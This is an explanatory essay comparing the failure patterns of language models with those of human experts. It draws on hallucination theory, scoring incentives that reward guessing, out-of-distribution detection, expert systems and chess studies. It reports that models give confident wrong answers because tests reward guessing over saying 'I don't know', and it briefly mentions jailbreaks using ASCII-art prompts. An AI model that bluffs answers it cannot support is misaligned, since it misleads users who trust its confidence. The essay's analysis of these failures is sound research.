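# How language models fail differently from human experts

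## The claim and the terms it needs

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, then train it further to hold a conversation and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on language models, and people now ask them questions they would once have asked a doctor, a lawyer or an accountant. Many people believe that models and human experts make different kinds of mistakes. In this view, models produce absurd statements in confident language, while experts become gradually less reliable near the edge of their specialty and know when to stop.

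The best-known version of this view appeared in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in January 2025. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) begin with safeguards that institutions already have. Casinos rotate dealers because people make mistakes when they repeat a task for too long. Hospital staff mark the limb before an operation and count the instruments so that none is left inside the patient. Such safeguards work because people can guess when and where others will go wrong. Human errors cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge and become more frequent with fatigue. People also tend to show their ignorance. For example, someone who gets calculus problems wrong will often answer "I don't know" to questions about calculus.

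Schneier and Sanders argue that model errors are spread about evenly across topics and come with no sign of doubt. A model might be as likely to propose that cabbages eat goats as to make a mistake in calculus, and it states the absurd claim as confidently as a true one. A checker who concentrates on difficult topics or waits for a sign of doubt would miss such errors, so Schneier and Sanders want either models with more human-like mistakes or new kinds of check. Their essay argues from examples and contains no measurements. They also acknowledge that some model failures resemble human ones. Models change their answers when a question is reworded slightly, but so do respondents to opinion polls. Some models recall the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle, perhaps as people do. Many tricks that get a model to break its rules resemble tricks people play on each other,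 although no person would fall for a dangerous question spelled out in pictures made of keyboard characters.

Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a related case in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in the Yale Review in June 2026. The title comes from a recent term for the way AI models do very well on some problems and fail on others that look much the same to a person. In people, skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks, so an examiner can test a few and infer the rest. That inference is unsafe for models. Mitchell adds that models lack a sense of when to be unsure and struggle with tasks far enough from their training data. As one example, she cites a 2025 finding by Apple researchers that an irrelevant remark about the size of some kiwis could cause models of that time to make arithmetic errors.

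The two essays describe slightly different patterns. If errors fall evenly over all topics, a question's distance from the training data should not predict them, but it should if models struggle with unfamiliar material. Both can be true, depending on how the questions are sorted. Errors may look random when people sort questions by subject and difficulty, as they usually do, but might fall into clear groups if the questions were sorted by resemblance to the training text, which users cannot see.

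### The opposing view

John Harvey, a retired air marshal of the Royal Australian Air Force with a doctorate in computer science, disputes the contrast between language models' failures and those of human experts. *AIs are only human* lists thirty sources of error in language models and looks for a counterpart to each among human experts. A model that was not trained on the relevant facts resembles a specialist who talks confidently outside the specialty. Invented content resembles the testimony of a witness who sincerely misremembers. Models guess because their tests penalise "I don't know", as students do when they know that a blank scores zero. The only entry for which Harvey accepts no human parallel is the hidden damage that can follow when developers shrink a model to run it more cheaply.

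The parallels are apt and show that people can be confidently wrong too, but they don't show how often this happens. Harvey's experts are more than two dozen different people, many of them bad at their jobs, whereas a single model can show most of these faults in an afternoon. Schneier and Sanders could accept nearly the whole list. They grant that people occasionally make random and incomprehensible mistakes, but hold that this is rare and that institutions tend to keep such people away from decisions. So the dispute is partly about how often these mistakes happen and partly about whether the expert notices them. Harvey compares the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar queries to a specialist facing a case unlike any before. The specialist may well fail too, but the comparison doesn't settle whether he would call a colleague first.

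This side has begun to get support from experiments as well as analogies. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares people with 46 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on everyday reasoning. Some of its prompts come in pairs that differ only in framing or in a single word. People and models are inconsistent in similar ways, and failures that seem peculiar to one model also appear in the others. The people's accuracy was fairly low, which leaves room for more mundane explanations. Participants may have paid little attention, or some may have pasted in a chatbot's answers. The paper discusses both possibilities.

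### Five features of a failure profile

To usefully ask whether models err "like people", we have to specify in what respect. A failure profile describes a system's errors by five features: location, kind, warning, decline and sharing.

Location means which items go wrong. If one waiter forgets long orders and another forgets orders at random, they may forget the same number of dishes, but a notepad for large tables helps only the first. Kind means what the wrong answer is like. When a visitor asks the way to the station, one passer-by may send them a street too far, while another may name a street that does not exist.

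Models' and people's errors can match in location but differ in kind. In a digit-span memory test, the subject repeats a string of digits. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) reports that models and people who fail on the same trials often fail in different ways. Under one way of prompting the models, 87% of their wrong strings had the correct length, compared with 55% of people's. The models frequently reproduced the entire string with one or two wrong digits in the middle, which people seldom do. Errors match more closely on other tasks. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) sorts errors on grid puzzles into seven cognitive categories and finds that models' errors are distributed across them much as people's are, although order effects are weaker and less consistent in models.

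Warning is whether an error comes with a sign of doubt. A friend who gives you the wrong train time does less harm by saying "I think it's the 8.15, but check" than by saying "8.15". Decline is how accuracy falls as problems become less familiar. A home cook's dinners get gradually worse as they move into a foreign cuisine, while a bread machine makes good bread until someone puts in the wrong flour, and then the loaf is inedible. Sharing is whether other people or other models make errors on the same items. If everyone in an office misspells the same client's name, a colleague who reads the letter won't catch the mistake.

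Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, leaves all five open. Suppose three advisers answer the same 100 questions and each gets 80 right:

| Questions | Right answers, adviser A | Right answers, adviser B | Right answers, adviser C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 routine | 48 | 40 | 50 |
| 30 less common | 24 | 24 | 30 |
| 20 rare | 8 | 16 | 0 |
| All 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Adviser A fits the popular picture of an expert, with accuracy that falls from 96% to 80% to 40% as questions get harder. Adviser B fits Schneier and Sanders's description of a model and is right 80% of the time, whatever the question. Adviser C is perfect up to a boundary and useless beyond it. Suppose also that A's wrong answers are near misses that A's colleagues make too, while B's are inventions that nobody else would come up with. A's and B's errors then differ in location, kind, decline and sharing, but the two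 advisers would rank equal on an exam that reports only the total score.

Shared errors make a second opinion less useful. Suppose two advisers are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4 questions in 100 (0.2 × 0.2), so comparing their answers will expose about 16 of the first adviser's 20 errors. If they err on exactly the same questions and give the same wrong answers, the comparison will expose none.

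People easily confuse two measures of how well an adviser's confidence warns of errors. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If an adviser is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right, and more generally P(correct | stated confidence = c) = c for every level c that it uses. Discrimination is the degree to which confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Suppose A states 96% confidence on routine questions, 80% on less common ones and 40% on rare ones, while B states 80% on everything. Both are perfectly calibrated, but B lacks discrimination, so its stated confidence doesn't help anyone find its twenty wrong answers. Schneier and Sanders are talking about discrimination when they complain that a model sounds equally sure whether it is right or wrong, and so is Harvey in the entry he labels "poor calibration".

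Abstention means declining to answer, or passing the case to someone else. Discrimination helps in choosing when to abstain. If A abstains on the 20 questions A is least confident about, A drops the rare ones and gets 72 of the remaining 80 right, or 90%. B has no basis for choosing, so whichever 20 questions B drops, the expected accuracy on the rest stays at 80%.

### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

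Measuring decline requires a scale of unfamiliarity, and machine learning defines unfamiliarity in terms of distributions. The cases a system learns from come from a population in which some cases are common and others rare, a pattern statisticians call a distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it is now given. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as P_train(X,Y) ≠ P_deploy(X,Y), where X stands for the inputs and Y for the correct outputs. A case unlike those a system learned from is out of distribution. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) gives the example of a translation program trained on United Nations documents, for which new United Nations documents are in distribution and love letters presumably are not.

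Calling an input "out of distribution" means that something has changed, but doesn't specify what. Sometimes the inputs change while the rule that connects them to the right answers stays the same, which specialists call covariate shift. Mitchell describes a network that sorted images of skin lesions into benign and malignant with high accuracy, in part because photographs of malignant lesions often included a ruler. In a clinic that photographs lesions without rulers, the network would lose that cue, though the correct diagnoses would be the same. In other cases the input belongs to a category that the system never learned, and the system should reject it. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that most research on detecting unfamiliar inputs focuses on new categories, though some of it includes covariate shift. The paper lets the meaning of "distribution" depend on the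 application.

A model can be right on an out-of-distribution input and wrong on a familiar one, so even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would misjudge both cases if it were used to predict errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that researchers define the distribution by the task and the training data alone, without looking at the model. They then assume that the model does well inside the distribution and badly outside it.

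Researchers can misjudge which material is new to a model even when its training set is fixed. Developers train document classifiers on RVL-CDIP, a collection of documents sorted into categories such as letters, budgets and resumes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found that studies had tested these classifiers on receipts and business cards, assuming the collection contained neither. In fact, the budget category included receipts and the resume category included business cards. The researchers could not have known this, because the collection's creators never published definitions of its categories. The problem is much larger for language models, whose training text includes whatever web pages, books and transcripts their developers could get. Publication dates sometimes help identify material a model has not seen. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems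 published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones.

Nobody can list, even approximately, everything a person has learned from. A radiologist has learned from scans, but also from textbooks, colleagues' stories and a lifetime of looking at ordinary objects. The list would also keep changing, since people learn from a strange case while they are working on it. People also draw analogies from distant subjects. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, imagine a stuck doctor who begins to think of treatment as a war against the disease, to be contained like an invading army. If anything a person knows can bear on a problem by analogy, there is no clear boundary between cases inside and outside that person's experience. Researchers therefore have to measure unfamiliarity for people indirectly, for example by how rarely a specialist meets a given type of case.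 A study that compares human decline with machine decline is usually measuring unfamiliarity on two different scales.

### Brittle programs and graceful networks

The worry about abrupt failure is older than language models. In the 1980s, the successful AI programs were expert systems, which applied rules that human specialists had supplied. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) called them brittle, meaning that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually did not recognise their own limitations.

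His example was MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. It recommended antibiotics based on symptoms and laboratory tests. When used as intended, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial disease who worked under the same conditions. For a patient with cholera bacteria in his intestines, however, it recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of fluid loss long before the course ended. MYCIN was about as accurate as the specialists on its intended cases, but its failure profile was very different from theirs.

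MYCIN had one kind of warning, the message "unrecognized response", which it returned for a bacterium missing from its vocabulary. This amounted to abstention. The cholera case passed this check because the program recognised the words and had no concept of death. A language model accepts any text, so it lacks even this check. McCarthy acknowledged that a physician would know to treat the diarrhoea as well, but how much that protects patients depends on the physician.

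Lenat and colleagues traced brittleness to rules that had no connection to wider knowledge. In one of their examples, an expert enters the rule that a patient has a symptom if they answer yes when the doctor asks about it. The rule fails when someone lies, mishears the question or misremembers. A human reader supplies these exceptions without noticing, but the program can't, because the terms of the rule are arbitrary symbols to it. Their remedy, the CYC project, was to encode a huge amount of everyday knowledge by hand so that a program could work out the exceptions itself. They also gave an early account of why human performance should decline more gradually. When specialised knowledge doesn't apply, people fall back on increasingly general knowledge, which is weaker but still of some use. Their article gives little support for this account, mostly descriptions of how inventors and mathematicians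 worked and an invitation to the reader to introspect.

Another group of researchers, the connectionists, thought they had a machine that would fail the way people do. They built networks of simple connected units, the forerunners of today's models, in which each memory is spread over many connections. Engineers already used the term "graceful degradation" for a system losing its functions gradually rather than all at once. Coyne (2023), in *Imperfect patterns*, quotes three leading connectionists, Rumelhart, McClelland and Hinton, as claiming that retrieval in their model "degrades gracefully both under degraded input and under damage". Kutztown University's teaching page, *PDP Pattern Associator Model to Illustrate Learning and Graceful Degradation*, contrasts this with conventional programs, which can fail completely after a small fault in the input or the hardware. A person, by contrast,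 can still recognise a familiar object in a slightly blurred photograph, and a brain injury impairs a person more or less according to its extent.

In a network of this type, a cue with one wrong detail still activates the right memory most strongly, unless the error brings the cue closer to another memory. But the network can recover the right answer only if it has already stored it. Given an unfamiliar question, it still settles on whatever stored pattern fits best, so the mechanism that makes it robust to noise can also give a complete but wrong answer. The connectionists claimed that networks tolerate noise and damage, which does not imply that they can handle questions outside what they have learned. Brachman and Levesque (2022) wrote in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* that systems trained on large amounts of data were brittle, just as expert systems had been. Their examples,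 which include early GPT models and self-driving cars, predate today's chatbots.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Reasoning about how developers train models can show that a method rewards guessing over admitting ignorance, but it cannot provide the error rate of any particular product. Studies of human experts show how accuracy and confidence change outside a specialty, but researchers often pick the cases and test experts without the colleagues and reference books they would consult at work. Patients who confabulate, giving false accounts without meaning to deceive, show that a human brain can produce fluent falsehoods with no sign of doubt. Their condition comes from injury or illness, so they are a poor guide to how often healthy specialists do the same.

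An experiment that changes one detail of a familiar problem comes closest to isolating a cause, but the changed problem may be rare in practice, and a newer model may solve it. Studying location and sharing requires comparing people's and models' answers to each question under similar conditions. Even then, as the digit strings show, people and models can fail on the same item with different kinds of wrong answers. Measurements of confidence are relevant to warning, but the results depend on whether the researcher measures a percentage that the model states, the probability that it assigns to its words, or the tone of its reply.

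Court and hospital records document errors made when the stakes were real, but only the errors that somebody caught. They also rarely show how many correct answers came from the same source. They can therefore establish that a type of error happens and what its consequences were, but not how common it is. Trials in which people check a model's output can measure how many errors the checkers catch, at least for the mix of errors in the trial. However, a checker who knows that researchers are watching probably looks harder than one at the end of an ordinary shift.

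## Theory: why a model can be wrong without showing doubt

### From scores to probabilities

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

P(token k) = e^(s_k) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + ... + e^(s_n))

Here s_k is the score of token k, n is the size of the vocabulary and e is about 2.718. If the only three candidates had scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of −98, −99 and −100 would give the same percentages, because only the gaps between scores matter. The probabilities always add up to 100%, even when every candidate is poor. The program then picks a token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and starts on the next one.

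These percentages describe how likely each token is to come next in text like the training text, not how likely the finished statement is to be true. Once a model has written "The capital of Australia is Syd", the token "ney" is almost certain, even though it makes the sentence false. A popular myth can have a high probability because so many people have written it down. There are many ways to word a true statement, and each wording can have a low probability because they divide the total between them.

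A reply can also hide uncertainty that is present in the model's probabilities. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although he was born in the autumn. The variation suggests that the model had spread its probability over many dates. Anyone who asked only once would have seen one date, with no sign of doubt.

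### Confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that one common family of neural networks gives a single class a high probability, rather than spreading probability evenly, on inputs far from the training data. These networks are classifiers, which sort inputs such as images into a fixed set of classes and use the softmax to give each class a probability. They are built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged.

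A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions. Within a region, each class's score changes at a constant rate as the input moves in a straight line. Some regions are infinitely large, and multiplying all the numbers in an input by a larger and larger factor eventually moves it into one of them, where it stays. From then on, the scores change at constant but different rates, so the gap between the top score and the others widens without limit.

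The effect appears even with two classes whose scores are 2a and a, where a grows with the input's distance from the training data. The network's confidence in the first class is e^(2a)/(e^(2a) + e^a), which simplifies to 1/(1 + e^(−a)). That is 0.5 at a = 0, 0.73 at a = 1 and 0.99 at a = 5. Confidence rises because the input is further from the training data, even though it resembles the first class no more closely.

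The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes have scores that respond to the input in exactly the same way within a region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition. Dividing all the scores by a fixed number only delays the rise in confidence, and rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't catch the inputs on which confidence is high. Some other classifiers don't have this problem. A radial basis function network scores an input by its closeness to stored examples, and far from all of them it gives each class nearly the same probability. When Hein and colleagues trained ReLU image classifiers to give even probabilities on noise, confidence also fell on many unrelated images, with little change in accuracy on the original task.

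The proof relies on scaling up an input indefinitely, so it doesn't apply directly even to images, whose pixels have a maximum brightness. Language models are further still from its assumptions. Each input token comes from a fixed list and has a fixed set of numbers attached, so it can't be scaled up. A strange prompt is an unusual combination of ordinary tokens. Language models also normalise their internal values, repeatedly rescaling them to a standard size, which stops the final scores from growing without limit.

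So the theorem doesn't show that a language model becomes more certain as questions become stranger. But a model with limited scores can still be almost certain of an answer, since a lead of 10 points over a single rival gives a probability of 99.995%. Normalisation doesn't reduce that lead just because a question is unfamiliar. Hein's result means we can't assume that a network will automatically be unsure about unfamiliar inputs. Whether it is unsure depends on its design and on what its training rewarded.

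### Why error-free text still leads to errors

Developers call the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large collection of text, pretraining. It produces a "base model", which post-training turns into a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, explain confident errors differently at each stage. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) is a later revision of the argument for the journal Nature.

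For pretraining, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* makes the generous assumption that the training text contains no false statements. It then compares producing valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid, and shows that a base model that does badly at judging will also produce errors.

To make this exact, they divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and set up what amounts to a quiz. Half the items are valid statements, which turn up as often as they do in the training text. The other half are random picks from E. Any language model can take this quiz. It "passes" a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem is

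err ≥ 2 × err_quiz − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's output that is wrong and err_quiz is the share of quiz items it misjudges. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration.

The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the quiz. If the model classifies an error as valid, that error has a probability above 1/|E| in the model's output but only 1/(2|E|) in the quiz, so it counts at least twice as much in the output. If the model classifies a valid statement as an error, it has given too low a probability to something in the training text. When δ is small, the statements that the model rates as improbable still make up about the right total share of its output. The valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of the output, so errors make up the rest of that share.

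If a person's birthday is missing from the training text and the model must name a date, it can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the 1/364 cutoff, so the model rejects every date in the quiz, including the right one, and gets half the items wrong. The bound is then 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which matches how often a random date is wrong.

The quantity δ compares the share of the model's output made up of statements to which it assigns a probability above the threshold with the share of the training text made up of those same statements. It differs from calibration in the usual sense, though the two are easy to confuse. Pretraining tends to make the two shares equal, because if they differed, simply scaling the probabilities of those statements up or down would fit the text better, and pretraining searches for such improvements.

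### Facts seen only once

A model rarely gets English plurals wrong because they follow a pattern and it has seen countless correct examples. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen it has to guess. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a second lower bound on a base model's error rate, which is roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong.

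The error rate depends on facts the model has seen because they give an estimate of how much it has not seen, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, there are probably many species still unrecorded, and the chance that the next bird belongs to one of them is about 20%. In the same way, if many of the birthdays in a text appear only once, the text probably leaves out many others.

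The word "roughly" covers several correction terms. In full, the bound is

err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of the N training examples that appear once and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. It holds with a probability of at least 99%. For birthdays m is 364. With s = 0.20 and δ = 0, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, while a billion guarantee about 19%. Both figures are averages over questions that come up as often as they do in the training text, so a celebrity's birthday counts for much more than a stranger's.

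The proof also assumes that each fact has one correct answer, that this answer is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions, and that there is only one way to write it. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the text contains mistakes, when a fact can take several forms or when users ask different questions from those in the text. The assumption of randomness is less safe, because one real fact often helps predict another. For example, a scientist's field narrows down the likely title of their dissertation.

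*Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that Kalai and Vempala's earlier version of this framework has no separate notion of truth. In that version, a fact is whatever belongs to the range of documents that the training text comes from. For a model trained on Wikipedia, every statement missing from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination, including true ones. The newer version lets the analyst define errors as falsehoods, but only by assuming that the training text contains none.

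The bound is a minimum, and models often do worse for other reasons. Base models rarely get national capitals wrong, because these appear often in the text. References to books and articles also tend to appear in several places, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network may store such details less reliably than a database would. Models can also miscount letters, which has nothing to do with missing facts. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models receive the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and reliably found one D.

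In a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical", though the Nature version cites a later study by Miao and Kearns that largely supports the link between errors and facts seen once. If the link is right, a model's errors cluster around rare facts and tasks its design handles poorly, whereas Schneier and Sanders argue that errors are spread evenly across topics. The paper's theory also explains why the wrong answers are convincing. The model has learned from many examples what a date or a dissertation title looks like, even where it has not learned the right one. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different title, and all three were convincing but wrong. Asking a second model would therefore have exposed the error here, even though its answer was also wrong.

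### Models that may say "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues state that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, though people often cite their work as proof that language models will always hallucinate. They describe a system that answers questions using a calculator and a list of stored questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. The theorem still holds for this system, but the system says "I don't know" much more often than its training text does, which makes δ large and the bound too weak to require any errors. In *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, OpenAI also rejects the claim of inevitability because models can abstain.

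Such a system can have a large δ and still state its confidence accurately. Someone who answers only when certain, and is always right when they do, is perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense. The theorem therefore allows a model to give few wrong answers and state its confidence accurately, provided it does not also reproduce the statistics of its training text.

Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough. The proof for arbitrary facts holds no matter how many such examples the text contains. A likely reason is that people write "I don't know" about things they don't know, which has little to do with what a model trained on their writing doesn't know. A base model can learn how often people admit ignorance without learning when it should do so itself.

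### Why models keep guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain at the right moments, and it has reduced hallucinations considerably. Kalai and colleagues blame the remaining ones on how developers test models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model that is 30% sure of its answers would average 0.3 points per question by guessing and zero by abstaining. Even a random guess at someone's birthday would average 1/365 of a point. Guessing therefore always scores better on average, and a developer who picks the version with the highest score will tend to pick one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave slight credit for admitting ignorance.

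SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how much a single score can hide. Kalai and colleagues gave it to two small OpenAI models:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 21% | 43% |

o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess. With that instruction, GPT-5-mini left only 1.5% of the questions unanswered. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, and its errors rose to 76.7%. Because one instruction removed almost all the doubt GPT-5-mini had shown, a confident reply is weak evidence that a model has no information about its own uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues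 also cite findings that a model's internal activity carries some information about whether its answer is right.

Mathematically, guessing raises a model's expected score under right-or-wrong grading. The claim that this grading causes models to guess also depends on how developers behave, and the evidence for it is indirect. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI released it even though it often abstains and loses accuracy points by doing so. Other parts of post-training may also matter. For instance, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, but less closely afterwards.

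### A price for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to penalize errors and state the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than t sure, a right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and an error loses t/(1−t) points. For a model with confidence p, the expected score from answering is then p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t.

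At t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint gives the penalty as 2, a mistake corrected in the Nature version.) A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers, so it should abstain.

| Required confidence t | Cost of an error | Expected score when 60% sure | Expected score when 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
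| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and several national examinations use or have used them. The new part is to tell the model the penalty and to build it into the tests that developers already care about. If nobody states the penalty, a cautious model and a bold one may each suit different users, and no score can show which is better.

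In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tested a simple check for hallucinations on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The model answers twice and abstains if it judges its answers inconsistent. Under ordinary grading the check looked harmful because it lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, even though it also cut wrong answers. With an announced penalty of 1 point per error, the check raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 and improved the other three models' scores too.

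Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough, though. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative average scores when they answered without the consistency check, so they would have scored higher by saying "I don't know" to every question. The experiment also involved no training, so it shows that the new scoring would favour a more careful method, but not that models developed under it would hallucinate less. And users rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be, so even a model that abstains well when given a penalty would have to judge the seriousness itself when someone asks about a drug dose.

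### Learning when to be unsure

Kalai and colleagues note that exams reward students for bluffing too, but people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, where a confident mistake can be embarrassing or worse. In their account, language models are always in the position of a student taking an exam.

The sociologist Harry Collins (2024) argues in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that knowledge belongs to groups and that individuals acquire it by becoming members. Small children learn language and the difference between truth and lies from their families. School adds more specialised skills, and a profession adds its own, including much that its members never put into words. A language model learns first from internet text and gets its moral training afterwards, when developers try to correct what it has learned. When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was,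 it listed six of his books. One did not exist, one had the wrong title and date, and two were other people's books with altered titles. Collins argues that the program makes things up so fluently because it never had the early upbringing in which people learn that truth matters.

Collins, Thorne, Newbury and Evans extended the argument in the journal *AI & Society* in 2026 with a list of thirteen weaknesses of language models. According to Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), they argue that people acquire a "classroom sensibility" from an early age, which includes a sense of when evidence is sufficient and when to admit uncertainty. In their view, models instead have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer even without a reliable basis.

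The statistical account also predicts much of this, since it too expects fluent answers without grounds. The two accounts differ over what would change a model's behaviour. If admitting uncertainty required an upbringing in a human community, GPT-5-mini should not have declined to answer 63% of the SimpleQA questions. Collins can reply that the developers' later corrections are, as he describes them, a kind of socialisation after the fact. But then his account fits a model that bluffs and a model that abstains equally well, and cannot predict which a new model will do. The statistical account does better here because it points to the scoring, which people can check and change.

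The sociological account is more useful for explaining how models handle conflicting evidence. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, compare how scientists build knowledge with how models gather data, and return to a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained why they had ignored a fringe paper. If such decisions rest on unwritten knowledge within a small group, as Collins's general theory implies, we should expect a model that has read the paper but never heard the physicists talk to take it too seriously. The bounds of Kalai and colleagues don't cover this case, because they assume error-free training text and concern missing facts rather than claims that are present but not credible. Elsewhere, Kalai and colleagues list false training text as a cause of errors, but that doesn't identify which published claims a model will wrongly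 believe.

The sociological account therefore makes its own prediction about where models fail. They should do unusually badly on new or disputed claims that specialists have dismissed in conversation but nobody has yet rebutted in print, and they should improve once someone publishes a rebuttal. Researchers could test this by giving models pairs of similar papers, one that specialists took seriously and one that they ignored, and asking which is which.

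Even a success would not show that models need a human upbringing, because they may only need to read the conversations. Collins holds that thorough immersion in a group's language can be nearly as good as full membership, so he might expect transcripts to produce the same improvement that a statistician would expect.

Scientists from other fields would be a useful comparison in such a test, because they had the upbringing and schooling but don't belong to the specialist group. If the sense of when evidence is sufficient comes from general socialisation, they should notice that they can't judge the fringe paper and say so. If it comes from membership of the specialist group, they may be fooled almost as easily as the model.

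## Studies of human experts beyond familiar problems

Collins assumes that people who grew up among other people can usually tell when a question is beyond them. People who contrast experts with language models often also assume that experts' accuracy falls only gradually as problems become less familiar. Psychologists have tested both ideas, but mostly in different professions for each. Chess suits research on accuracy because every serious player has a rating and researchers can alter a position one piece at a time. Much of the evidence on confidence comes from doctors and weather forecasters.

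### Chess positions that make no sense

Chess federations rate players on the Elo scale. The average is about 1500 points and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings vary, is 200. A candidate master (2000 to 2200 points) is about three standard deviations above average, and a grandmaster (above 2500) is more than five.

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed three players a board for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. On middle-game positions from real games, with about 25 pieces, a master placed about 16 correctly, a good amateur 8 and a beginner 4. When the pieces were scattered at random, the master's advantage vanished, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. Chase and Simon proposed that nobody can hold more than a handful of items in short-term memory, but that a master's items are larger. A master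 sees one familiar group, or "chunk", where a beginner sees five separate pieces. A random board contains hardly any of these groups, so chunking gives the master little help.

Psychologists cited this result for decades as proof that expertise disappears on meaningless material, although it came from very few players. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments in which players saw random boards for three to ten seconds. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in 12 of them, and the exception was the original study of three players. If skill made no difference, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 600 times. But the advantage was small. Players rated 400 Elo points higher recalled about one more piece on a random board, compared with five more on a real one. The likely reason is that stronger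 players have stored so many patterns that a random board occasionally contains one by chance. They did not seem to be guessing more.

Experts lose most of their advantage on random boards, but they don't fall below novices. To find out whether the loss is gradual, we need boards that are only slightly strange. *Recall of random and distorted chess positions* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) found that recall also suffers when a real position is mirrored. In *Mental Imagery and Chunks*, Gobet placed the pieces on the intersections between squares instead of in the middle of them, and 36 players, from weak amateurs to grandmasters, recalled much less. Neither change affects which pieces attack or defend which, and critics would call a program brittle if it lost that much accuracy after such a superficial change.

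The comparison is a little unfair to the players. They don't become grandmasters by memorising boards in a few seconds, and with more time they could presumably work out what a mirrored position means. They lose accuracy quickly in these experiments, but they can also see that a board is odd, which gives them a warning. Chase and Simon's master complained afterwards about positions that looked "unreasonable", even though those positions came from real games.

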